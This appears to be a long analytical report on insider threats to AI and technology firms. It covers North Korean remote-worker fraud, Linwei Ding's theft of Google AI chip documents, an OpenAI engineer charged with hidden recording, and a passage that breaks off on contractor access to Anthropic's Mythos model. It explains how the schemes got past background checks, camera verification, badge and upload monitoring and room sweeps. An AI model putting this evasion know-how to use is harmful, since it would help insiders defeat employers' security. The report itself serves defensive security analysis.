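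**Appearance on camera.** In a Justice Department announcement of December 2024, an FBI official advised companies to require remote IT workers to appear on camera as often as possible. By October 2026, the FBI was warning that workers pay Americans to appear for them. The Ohio indictment alleges that the group arranged for an actor to attend an interview in person, and that one supposed employee used a form from a "psychologist" to avoid appearing on camera. The earlier advice still has some value, because a stand-in who must discuss the work every morning costs more than one who appears once. But Vong's employer saw someone on camera every day and still missed the substitution, because it did not compare that person with the passport photo.

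### What AI does to these signs

In Vong's case and in the Ohio allegations, the deception on camera depended on human stand-ins. North Korean workers also use AI tools along with stolen identities to get hired, Volz reports. According to a Korean-language VOA report by Jo Sang-jin (2026), the FBI listed fake applicants and employees among six main cyber threats on 30 November 2026 and said attackers increasingly use AI for this. Neither source measures how often a generated face or voice has got someone a job.

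Warning signs in written applications have probably lost the most value. The FBI's January 2025 advice included checking CVs for typos, which any current language model can remove. Fluent answers in a video interview are also weaker evidence when an applicant can read them from a second screen. Asking applicants to explain their own earlier work, with follow-up questions, should remain more useful, though a model given the interview audio can help with those answers too.

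Generated faces and voices could defeat the comparison that would have exposed Vong's double. If software gave the worker the face on the passport and the same voice in every meeting, two screenshots would match. A related fraud shows how readily people trust a familiar face on a call. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes hackers who replayed secretly recorded videos of earlier victims in fake meetings and stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. These hackers were not applying for jobs, and they used real footage. A face generated live might respond when someone unexpectedly asks the person to turn sideways or pick up a cup, which a recording cannot do.

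AI has much less effect on the physical signs, because the laptop still has to be delivered somewhere, someone has to plug it in, and the wages have to reach an account.

### What a background check can establish

Most checks on new staff establish that a person with a certain name exists, may work in the country and has no worrying record. They assume that this person will do the job. The schemes have got past each of the following checks, or found a way round it:

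| Check | What it can establish | How the schemes dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Government check of eligibility to work | The details belong to someone who may work in the United States | The Wang group had false verification information sent to Homeland Security in the names of real Americans |
| Identity documents | The details match a real person, if the document is genuine | Defendants in another case allegedly used forged US passports with a real American's details |
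| Documents shown on camera | The holder resembles the photograph | Vong showed his own |
| Interview in person | Somebody came and gave acceptable answers | The Ohio group allegedly arranged for an actor |
| Fingerprints or a drug test | The person who gave the sample has a clean result | Workers pay Americans to give the sample |

The first row comes from a Justice Department charging document against Kejia Wang, and the account of forged passports comes from a department indictment of January 2025. The FBI still recommends eligibility checks, passport checks and live verification because they create extra work for the fraudsters. These checks are most useful against stolen identities, because the real owner does not cooperate, so the organisers must forge something.

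A lent identity is harder to detect because the documents may be genuine. Vong, for example, was a citizen using his own. A fingerprint reader on the laptop might not have stopped him, since he could have touched it each morning and then left for the salon. Gekker and colleagues propose more thorough vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, which might uncover a second job or a false degree. But this would still examine the person who applied, so the employer would need to check separately who does the work.

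The FBI recommends what it calls "identity in depth", in which an employer repeats identity checks throughout the employment and combines many weak signs. This requires IT, personnel, security and the person's manager to share what they know. At Vong's company, for example, the chief executive had seen the passport and the senior developer knew the colleague's face, so together they could have checked whether the two matched.

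Requiring a combination of signs also reduces the number of honest staff who are flagged. In an invented example, a company has 5,000 honest remote employees, of whom 4% use remote-desktop software and 5% changed the delivery address for their laptop. The first sign alone would flag 200 people and the second 250, but only about ten would show both if the two signs are unrelated. Requiring both would also miss any impostor who showed only one.

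The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives, which could harm legitimate employees and exclude qualified applicants. It also advises against relying on lists of banned names. A ban on Andrew M.'s full name could have kept the real man out of a job, and the worker in China could still have applied under another stolen identity.

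## The Google engineer with undisclosed ties to Chinese companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computing systems in 2022 and 2023. During that time he took a senior post at a start-up in China and began planning one of his own. Unlike the North Korean workers, Ding worked under his real identity. Google knew his account and permissions, but not whom else he worked for. His case has been through a full trial, so much of the evidence is public. Prosecutors have also charged an employee of another AI developer, OpenAI.

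### What Ding could read

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers train it on thousands of chips at once, using software to divide the work and pass results between them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding helped graphics processing units (GPUs), a common type of AI chip, run efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential documents about GPUs, the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs, and the software that joins these chips into one machine.

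The charges list seven categories of trade secrets, covering chips, software and a custom network card, but no model weights. A team that understood these documents might build a better system for training its own models, though the prosecution and defense disagreed at trial about how much an outsider could learn from them.

The government's count of files grew as the case went on. It was more than 500 in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 in the 2025 version. The final count was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government claimed 105 of these documents as trade secrets.

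### The two companies

According to The Wire China, which covered the trial, Ding started talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without much success. In May 2022 Ding spoke to Yuan Ye, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, and on 21 May he uploaded the first 129 files to a personal account. In June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Ding accepted and kept his job at Google.

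That August, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about an internal Google library. Ding suggested waiting until he was in China. He added that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. Ding still worked at Google, and the exchange makes it hard to believe that he didn't understand the rules.

Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings where Rongshu sought investors. He resigned from Rongshu in April 2023 and set up his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to link thousands of chips to train AI models. He then applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains new companies.

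MiraclePlus asked for references. Prosecutors said Ding created an email account in the name of a Google vice-president who had never met him, and a MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address. If the intern had contacted the vice-president through Google instead, Google could have learned about Zhisuan four months earlier.

### 587 days

The dates below come from the 2025 indictment and The Wire China.

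| Date | Event | Days since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads the first files | 0 |
| 13 June 2022 | Emails about the job at Rongshu begin | 23 |
| 17 April 2023 | Rongshu's chief executive tells investors that Ding is its chief technology officer | 331 |
| 2 May 2023 | The main series of uploads ends | 346 |
| 30 May 2023 | Ding applies to MiraclePlus for Zhisuan | 374 |
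| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | 552 |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files from China, and Google notices within days | 560 |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator interviews him and closes the case | 566 |
| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns | 584 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google acts on a tip and finds the earlier uploads | 587 |

Google therefore took 587 days, or about 19 months, to discover the copying, and the delay may have been longer. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that prosecutors described 18 months of copying and uploading up to April 2023, which would put the start in about October 2021. That period may include copying Ding did before the first upload.

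Most of the damage happened early. By the end of July 2022, Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the 105 that the government called trade secrets. A review one week after the first upload would have found 129 files. A review a year after that upload would have been too late to stop any of the main series of uploads, although Google could still have tried to keep Ding from using the files.

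Google's automatic filters didn't catch the copying. The volume of ordinary activity also made it harder to spot, because Google's software for tracking transfers records about six million events a day. If each file counted as one event, Ding's first batch made up roughly one in 46,000 of that day's total. A filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless events would produce about 600 false alarms a day.

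### The case Google closed too early

Google caught the last uploads quickly. On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, sent 66 files from his work computer to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google staff, and the security team suspected he was leaving and might recruit colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, called Ding by video at 9 a.m. California time on 8 December, when it was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that he didn't think Ding was in the office. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his own work, and denied having another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and Fuller closed the case.

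Google asked Ding about his earlier transfers instead of checking its own record of them. A check would probably have exposed him that day, since Google found the main series when it searched his history three weeks later. Fuller had a reasonable explanation, and many employees who save a few files are only preparing a CV. But once an alert has identified an employee, searching that person's history takes far less work than filtering everyone's transfers.

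According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so this was after he signed the statement. He also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

### What Google already held

Four kinds of evidence connected Ding, the files and the outside companies:

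| Evidence | What it showed | Did Google hold it before the tip? |
|---|---|---|
| Upload records | Ding had been sending confidential files to his own account since May 2022 | Yes, for up to 19 months |
| Building-entry records, compared with the laptop's network address | His badge was in California while his laptop was in China | Yes, for about three weeks |
| Camera footage | A colleague scanned his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December | Yes, for about three weeks |
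| His presentation in Beijing | He headed a Chinese company that proposed to copy and improve Google's system | No, but MiraclePlus published a summary the next day |

Google had designed an alert for when an employee's badge was scanned in one place while their network address was in another. The 2025 indictment describes this "Impossible Location Signal" as one of the company's protections, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch in Ding's case. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge was an intern, and she did it at his request. She testified that staff often did this for one another after Google began requiring them to come to the office. If so, many such mismatches would come from employees avoiding the office, not from theft. Ding's mismatch would have been much more informative when combined with the upload alert about him from the same week.

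Google may also have held a record that named the outside party. In August 2023 Ding uploaded a demonstration video from his work computer to his personal account, and three days later an executive at MiraclePlus watched it. The Wire China attributes both facts to logs from the work computer. Because the video was in a personal account, it is unclear whether anyone at Google could have seen the record of the viewing before the investigation.

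Google could make sense of the rest only after it learned about the presentation. Someone whose identity is not public told the company about it in late December, and within an hour Google had suspended Ding's access to its internal network. Google did not lock his laptop until the next morning, and by then Ding had deleted thousands of files. The activity logs recorded the deletion and still showed the uploads.

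Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's home the next day, one day before his flight. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems fair for December 2023, when the company had the right suspect and let him go. But it is harsher than the evidence supports for May 2022, when nothing had yet drawn attention to Ding among millions of daily transfers.

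### How an employer could find an undeclared job

Ding's employment agreement barred him from other work that "directly relates to" Google's business. Both indictments describe this rule, but neither describes any check on whether staff followed it. A yearly declaration would have been useful mainly as evidence afterwards, because Ding lied even when an investigator asked him directly.

An employer can learn more from what the other company publishes, because a start-up that wants investors has a reason to advertise its founder. MiraclePlus's summary named Ding and promoted a computing platform he had built at Google. Suppose an employer searches such announcements for its own name and finds 1,000 founders in a year. If 980 have already left the company, comparing the names with the staff list leaves 20 people to ask about. Some of those 20 will have permission, and others will only share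 a name with an employee, a particular risk when the announcement is in another script.

A search of public announcements would not find someone who kept their ties to a company private. Ding worked with Rongshu for months before its chief executive named him to investors, and even then only in private meetings. Even a perfect search might therefore have found nothing until 25 November 2023, long after the main uploads had ended.

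### What the jury heard about secrecy

Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that the government had to prove that each of the 105 documents was secret, protected and valuable because it was secret. The defence argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could read many of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). A defence expert thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the documents.

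The first argument has some merit, because information is harder to call secret when thousands of people can read it. But a company can share a design with everyone who needs it and still keep it from competitors. According to the 2025 indictment, Google limited the trade secrets to staff whose duties related to them. The expert's point is about value, but a document that isn't enough to rebuild the whole system can still be valuable if it saves a competitor months of work.

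Krsulich said Ding had taken personal notes to remember his work, and that looking for a way to leave a large company was normal in Silicon Valley. She told jurors they were not there to decide whether he was a bad employee. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them to his personal account. They relied on his jobs in China, his promises to investors and his efforts to mislead Google.

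On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category. The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they considered trade secrets. They took about three hours, or less than two minutes per document. That speed suggests they spent little time on the defence's request to weigh each document separately, though they had already spent days hearing about the documents.

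### Why the judge overturned half the verdict

To convict Ding of theft of trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that he meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew that this would harm Google. To convict him of economic espionage, they had to show that he intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or a body connected to it, or knew that it would. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported.

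The government's difficulty was that its evidence about the Chinese state came from after the period covered by the charges, June 2022 to April 2023. Ding cited national AI policy in a presentation in November 2023 and applied to a state-backed talent programme in December. A Zhisuan memo from the same month contained a proposal to sell to government agencies. Prosecutors replied that he could have had the plan from the beginning, and that the download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

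In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But on 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government.

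January announcements calling this the first US conviction for AI-related economic espionage are therefore out of date. The proven outside party is Ding's own private company. An overseer should still notice how quickly the situation was changing, since Ding already had the files he took for a start-up when he began looking for state-controlled customers.

### The sentence and the appeal

*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reported that prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison. The defence wanted three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria imposed a sentence of one year less a day, above the recommended range of zero to six months. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

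Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay about $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the amount of his fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, covering five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The sanctions are for trade-secret theft, so they do not conflict with his acquittal on espionage charges.

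### The earlier case at Twitter

Prosecutors had already accused employees of another American technology company, Twitter, of obtaining user data for a foreign state, Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships at Twitter from 2013 to 2015. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025) reports that a jury convicted him in 2022 of passing personal information about Saudi dissidents to the country's royal family. He received a sentence of more than three years. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence.

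On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one part of Abouammo's conviction, for falsifying an invoice to obstruct the FBI. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that prosecutors should have brought the charge in Seattle, where he created the invoice at home, not in California, where the investigators worked. The decision did not clear him of working for Saudi Arabia.

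At Twitter, a reviewer could compare the access log with the employee's duties and see that thousands of accounts had been accessed without a work reason. The same comparison at Google would not have raised suspicion about Ding, because his job gave him a reason to read documents about the company's chips. A reviewer there would have had to check where the documents went next.

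## The OpenAI engineer charged with recording meetings

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over a recorder hidden in a conference room that executives used. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, of recording conversations. Google's systems logged each file that Ding uploaded, but recording a conversation leaves no such log. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Most of what the public knows comes from their filings, and no jury has heard the evidence.

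### From the sweep to the arrest

On 30 September 2026 a specialist team searched the room for surveillance equipment and found the recorder behind the television, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). India TV's *Saudi man planted recording device at OpenAI HQ in US* calls the search routine, which suggests that OpenAI had no particular suspicion beforehand. OpenAI determined that someone had installed the recorder about two days before the search, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder's contents were encrypted.

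The room had no camera, but ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI* reports that cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near it about 12 times in the previous month, although he had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera inside. On 5 October, Alfozan entered the room and looked behind the television, according to the complaint described in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

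That same day he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors say he later collected the bag from lost property and reported some items missing, but did not mention the recorder.

If the complaint is accurate, the return visit is much better evidence than the 12 sightings, because people walk past a conference room for many reasons but rarely look behind its television. OpenAI obtained this evidence by watching the room before confronting anyone, whereas Google questioned Ding within a week of his last uploads and accepted his denial. Waiting was risky because the suspect was still at work. OpenAI told reporters that it restricted his access to systems and offices in stages and agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI.

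The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for a flight three days later, according to a prosecution memorandum reported in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

### Weeks of recordings

When the case became public on 13 October, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or removed "model weights, source code, or customer data". Those categories don't include a recording of executives discussing strategy, so India TV overstated OpenAI's claim when it took the statement to mean that no sensitive information had been stolen.

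Six weeks later, on 23 November, prosecutors said in a filing that investigators had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of these involved "what may be trade secrets". He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and kept AI-generated transcripts of some. He also appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, an online storage service. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

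Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, reports more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one of a meeting with a foreign government, and attributes them to the device behind the television. If OpenAI correctly dated the installation to 28 September, the device was there for at most 72 hours, so that one installation cannot account for all the recordings. Either someone had placed the same recorder there earlier and removed it, or there were other recorders. Prosecutors say that Alfozan's phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms.

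The sweep therefore found the device soon after it was placed, but long after the recording began. Sweeps are weak against anyone who removes a device between meetings, because a team can only find what is in the room that day. If a recorder stays in place for two days at a time and the team sweeps on one random day in every 30, each placement has about a 7% chance of discovery. Weekly sweeps would raise this to about 29%. The public accounts do not give OpenAI's schedule.

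### Why network monitoring had little to find

Data-loss prevention software had nothing to inspect in the conference room, because a conversation creates no file on the company's systems. A hidden recorder also has no account to list in an access register and no sign-ins to record in an audit log. The later steps that prosecutors describe took place mostly on Alfozan's own equipment. They say he kept the recordings on a personal computer. If he also uploaded them from there, OpenAI's monitoring probably would not have detected the transfer.

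Only a person looking behind the television could find the recorder directly. But a room can have a lock that opens only to listed badges, which works like a computer system's access register, and the lock's record of entries works like an audit log. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, yet the camera recorded him entering it on 5 October. It is unclear whether the door was usually locked, or whether OpenAI left it open that day to watch him.

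Physical searches would not catch an employee who records a meeting on a phone in their pocket, or one who attends legitimately and writes up the discussion at home for somebody else.

### The questions he put to an internal AI tool

OpenAI did have one kind of digital record that could have drawn attention to Alfozan. According to the complaint, he used a productivity tool to ask about the company's building addresses, its meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars, and where "leadership and exec" and outside partners met. Antena 3 identifies the tool as Codex, an OpenAI product, and reports that he repeatedly asked about the company's meetings with two Saudi bodies: Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. He allegedly looked for information about a visit by ministry officials on 9 September,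 and afterwards for internal information about it, such as messages between colleagues.

News reports of the filings don't mention anyone noticing these questions before 30 September. According to these reports, the investigation began with the discovery of the recorder, and investigators found the questions later. An earlier alert may have led to the sweep, but the descriptions of the sweep as routine make this less likely. OpenAI declined to comment on how it monitors staff, according to La Nación's *Surgen más datos sobre el empleado de OpenAI*, a Spanish version of a New York Times article.

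The questions would have been hard to spot in time. Anyone who organises a meeting asks about rooms and how many people they hold. Alfozan was also OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Antena 3, and had hosted an event attended by the Saudi minister, so some curiosity about a Saudi visit would be natural. The questions are more suspicious together, when a product engineer asks where executives meet, which outside partners are coming and what colleagues wrote about one foreign ministry. An analyst could have compared the questions with the camera footage from outside the executive room, but would first have needed a reason to look him up.

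Codex raises a question about least privilege because the reported filings do not establish whether it searched only the calendars and messages that Alfozan could already open. It may only have saved him time, but if it searched more widely, it gave him access that nobody had deliberately granted.

Investigators also found questions about recording devices, dated 24 to 30 September, in a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife. OpenAI would have had little reason to connect such an account with an employee before the FBI became involved.

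### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors have emphasised Alfozan's contacts with Saudi officials and royals. In the filing of 23 November, they said that he was in "frequent communication" with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was recording. In a filing three days earlier, his lawyer argued that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had been open with investigators, giving them access to his phone. The defence has described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

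| What prosecutors or reporters describe | Why it could suggest work for the Saudi state | What an innocent explanation could be |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October | Private contact with the ruling family continued until four days before his arrest | The royal was offering him a job at a Saudi AI initiative |
| Contact with the communications ministry in August and September, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha | He was allegedly asking OpenAI's tool about the same ministry | The minister came to San Francisco and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted |
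| A one-way flight to Riyadh booked for 12 October | Notes suggest that he planned to retrieve the devices before he left OpenAI | He was about to start parental leave, and his lawyer cites family and immigration reasons for the move |
| Plane tickets for his wife and baby, allegedly bought by a Saudi military official, and a consulate's offer to pay his bail | Saudi officials spent or offered money on his behalf | The family left, and the consulate made its offer, after his arrest, when a government might help any citizen |

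The messages about a job are ambiguous. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He said he would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested. An intelligence service with a source inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay, but this royal kept asking him to leave. The messages fit better with an attempt to hire him, though a recruiter might also hope that a new employee would bring secrets with him. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) and UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince* (2026) point out that the prosecution's filing does not claim that the royal told Alfozan to install a recorder or steal information.

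Many of his Saudi ties were public. In a September podcast, he said he and other Saudis in Silicon Valley had formed a group that advised Saudi organisations, including the kingdom's social insurance agency. Raed Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, listed him on its website as a venture partner alongside Prince Khalid bin Bader Al Saud. OpenAI could have found both with a web search, but Google could not have found Ding's work for Rongshu that way.

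A private motive is also possible. Antena 3 reports that in October Alfozan wrote to a member of the royal family about joining Echelon, an AI start-up that Prince Khalid founded, after OpenAI had listed its shares. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) notes that CNBC, its source, reported no accusation against the prince. Someone planning to work in the Saudi AI industry could find recordings of OpenAI's partnership talks useful without being anyone's agent. In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

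### What would show that he was an agent

Contact with officials is poor evidence by itself, since a well-connected engineer could know the same people as a spy. Evidence that somebody in Saudi Arabia told him what to find out, or received what he found, would be far stronger. Allegations in two other US cases went beyond contact. According to HS Today's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals with Acting as Agents of the PRC* (2025), prosecutors alleged that two Chinese nationals carried out tasks for China's Ministry of State Security, including arranging a hidden cash payment for information already supplied. In the Twitter case, Johnson and Hay's *Ex-Twitter employee accused of spying for Saudi Arabia granted bond* describes an alleged go-between and money from alleged co-conspirators.

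The reported filings against Alfozan describe no comparable instruction, delivery or payment. Dropbox records could show whether he shared the recordings and whether anyone else opened them. His messages could show whether a Saudi contact asked a question shortly before he put it to Codex, or later knew something that had come up only in a recorded meeting. If the files never left his control, it would be much more plausible that he acted out of curiosity or self-interest, though that would not explain why he kept such an orderly archive.

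Asking staff to declare outside roles is more useful when, as in this case, the employer can check their answers against public sources. If an employee declares a venture partnership and explains a visit to a ministry, the employer can keep him away from the relevant negotiations, and if he hides a tie that is listed on a website, it has a reason to look further. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI asked Alfozan for such a declaration, or what he said.

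### Release on bond

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court. In November, Vince Chhabria, the judge who presided over Ding's trial, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence that might support a more serious charge. Prosecutors then said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

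They filed their description of the recordings on 23 November, after the defence had quoted this admission in a new request for bail. At the hearing the next day, prosecutor Nick Parker said that one device held a total of 540 recordings and that Alfozan "had trade-secret material on his computer". This is compatible with the earlier admission because trade-secret theft, as in Ding's case, requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner, and possessing a recording does not prove that intention.

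Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan had to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. According to ABC Color's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026), he also may not contact OpenAI employees or see the company's information beyond what his defence needs.

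Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Federal law generally lets people record conversations in which they take part, so prosecutors stress that Alfozan neither attended these meetings nor had any right to. To convict him, they must prove that he deliberately recorded other people's private conversations, but they need not prove whom the recordings were for, which is the question that matters most to an overseer. A guilty verdict would therefore leave any outside party unidentified, unless prosecutors add the further charges they said in October might follow.

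### Access to OpenAI's code

Former staff have complained that OpenAI gives its employees wide access to its code. Asked about the Alfozan case, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company has a rigorous insider-risk programme to protect its employees, intellectual property and customer data. Outsiders can learn little from that statement about how many people can read the code or how closely anyone monitors them.

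The complaint concerns a different weakness from the one in the conference room. Alfozan allegedly needed a recorder because he could not attend executives' meetings. An employee with permission to read the code would need no device and would break no access rule by opening it. Wide access would also make it harder to interpret OpenAI's statement that it had no indication Alfozan had "inappropriately" accessed source code, because the more code an engineer is allowed to read, the less of his reading can count as inappropriate. Investigators would have to ask whether he read code unrelated to his work, or copied it somewhere.

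There is a reasonable case for wide access. Engineers find faults faster when they can read the systems their work depends on, and each restriction creates access requests that somebody has to review. A company could compromise by leaving ordinary product code open and restricting the code for training its most capable models.

### The case for compulsory vetting

Gekker and colleagues had already proposed vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. If a government made vetting compulsory, it could check applicants against intelligence that no employer has. A common rule would also prevent companies from losing applicants to less demanding rivals.

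Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says he is 90% sure there are Chinese spies in the AI laboratories. A researcher would not ordinarily see his own employer's counter-intelligence files, still less those of its rivals, so the figure is better treated as a personal estimate than as a finding. The Google case does not confirm his claim, because the judge acquitted Ding of espionage. But the lack of an espionage conviction is only weak evidence against the claim, since a capable spy might never be prosecuted.

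Even if he is right, the figure is almost no reason to suspect a particular Chinese colleague. Suppose the laboratories employ 10,000 people between them and each has the same small, independent chance of being a spy. If that chance were only about one in 4,300, there would be a 90% chance of at least one spy among them. That overall risk is still a good reason for a company to limit what any insider can take.

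### What vetting would have found, and the objections

Alfozan would probably have passed an ordinary background check. He had no criminal record, had been a permanent resident of the United States since September 2020 and had worked at Meta, Microsoft and SAP. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and granted him shares worth $2.2 million when he joined, so he had no obvious need for money. He would also have qualified under a rule based on immigration status like the one for the Pentagon's cloud, which accepts permanent residents.

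A deeper check might have uncovered his Saudi contacts, but the vetting officer would still have had to decide whether advising a social insurance agency and knowing a prince were reasons to refuse him. A standard strict enough to exclude him would also exclude many people with relatives, investors or former colleagues in foreign governments. Repeating the checks would help somewhat, because ties change after hiring, but they would still mostly find contacts rather than recording devices.

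Discrimination law limits what a company can do on its own. The Civil Rights Act forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and immigration law bars many decisions based on citizenship status. A company that stopped hiring Saudi or Chinese engineers would therefore probably break the law. Both laws have exceptions for certain government security requirements, so a compulsory scheme would have a firmer legal basis than a company's own ban. It could still be unfair if officers relied on foreign birth instead of evidence.

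Part of the objection about talent is that American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, and some would go elsewhere if they faced months of waiting or an unexplained refusal. A few might take their knowledge to the countries the vetters are worried about. Errors would make the problem worse, because when spies are rare, even a fairly accurate check will flag mostly innocent people.

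Officials mainly described the arrest in terms of competition between countries. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the arrest showed why the President's new Super Intelligence Force mattered, and Kash Patel, the FBI director, talked about protecting American innovation. Neither proposed a vetting rule in the announcement.

A government could reduce the burden by vetting only people who can reach model weights or the most sensitive research. That would spare most employees, but it might have missed Alfozan, who worked on OpenAI's product team. Making the recordings that prosecutors describe required access to a building but no access to a model.

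## Access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a contractor

In April 2026 a small online group began using Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its skill at hacking. The person who helped the group get access worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, whereas OpenAI had hired Alfozan directly. Anthropic therefore depended on another company to know who was using its models. The group's members appear to have been enthusiasts, and nobody has publicly linked them to a state or a competitor.

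### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic announced the model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can use. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Because the same skill can help companies repair their software or criminals break in, Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

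Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

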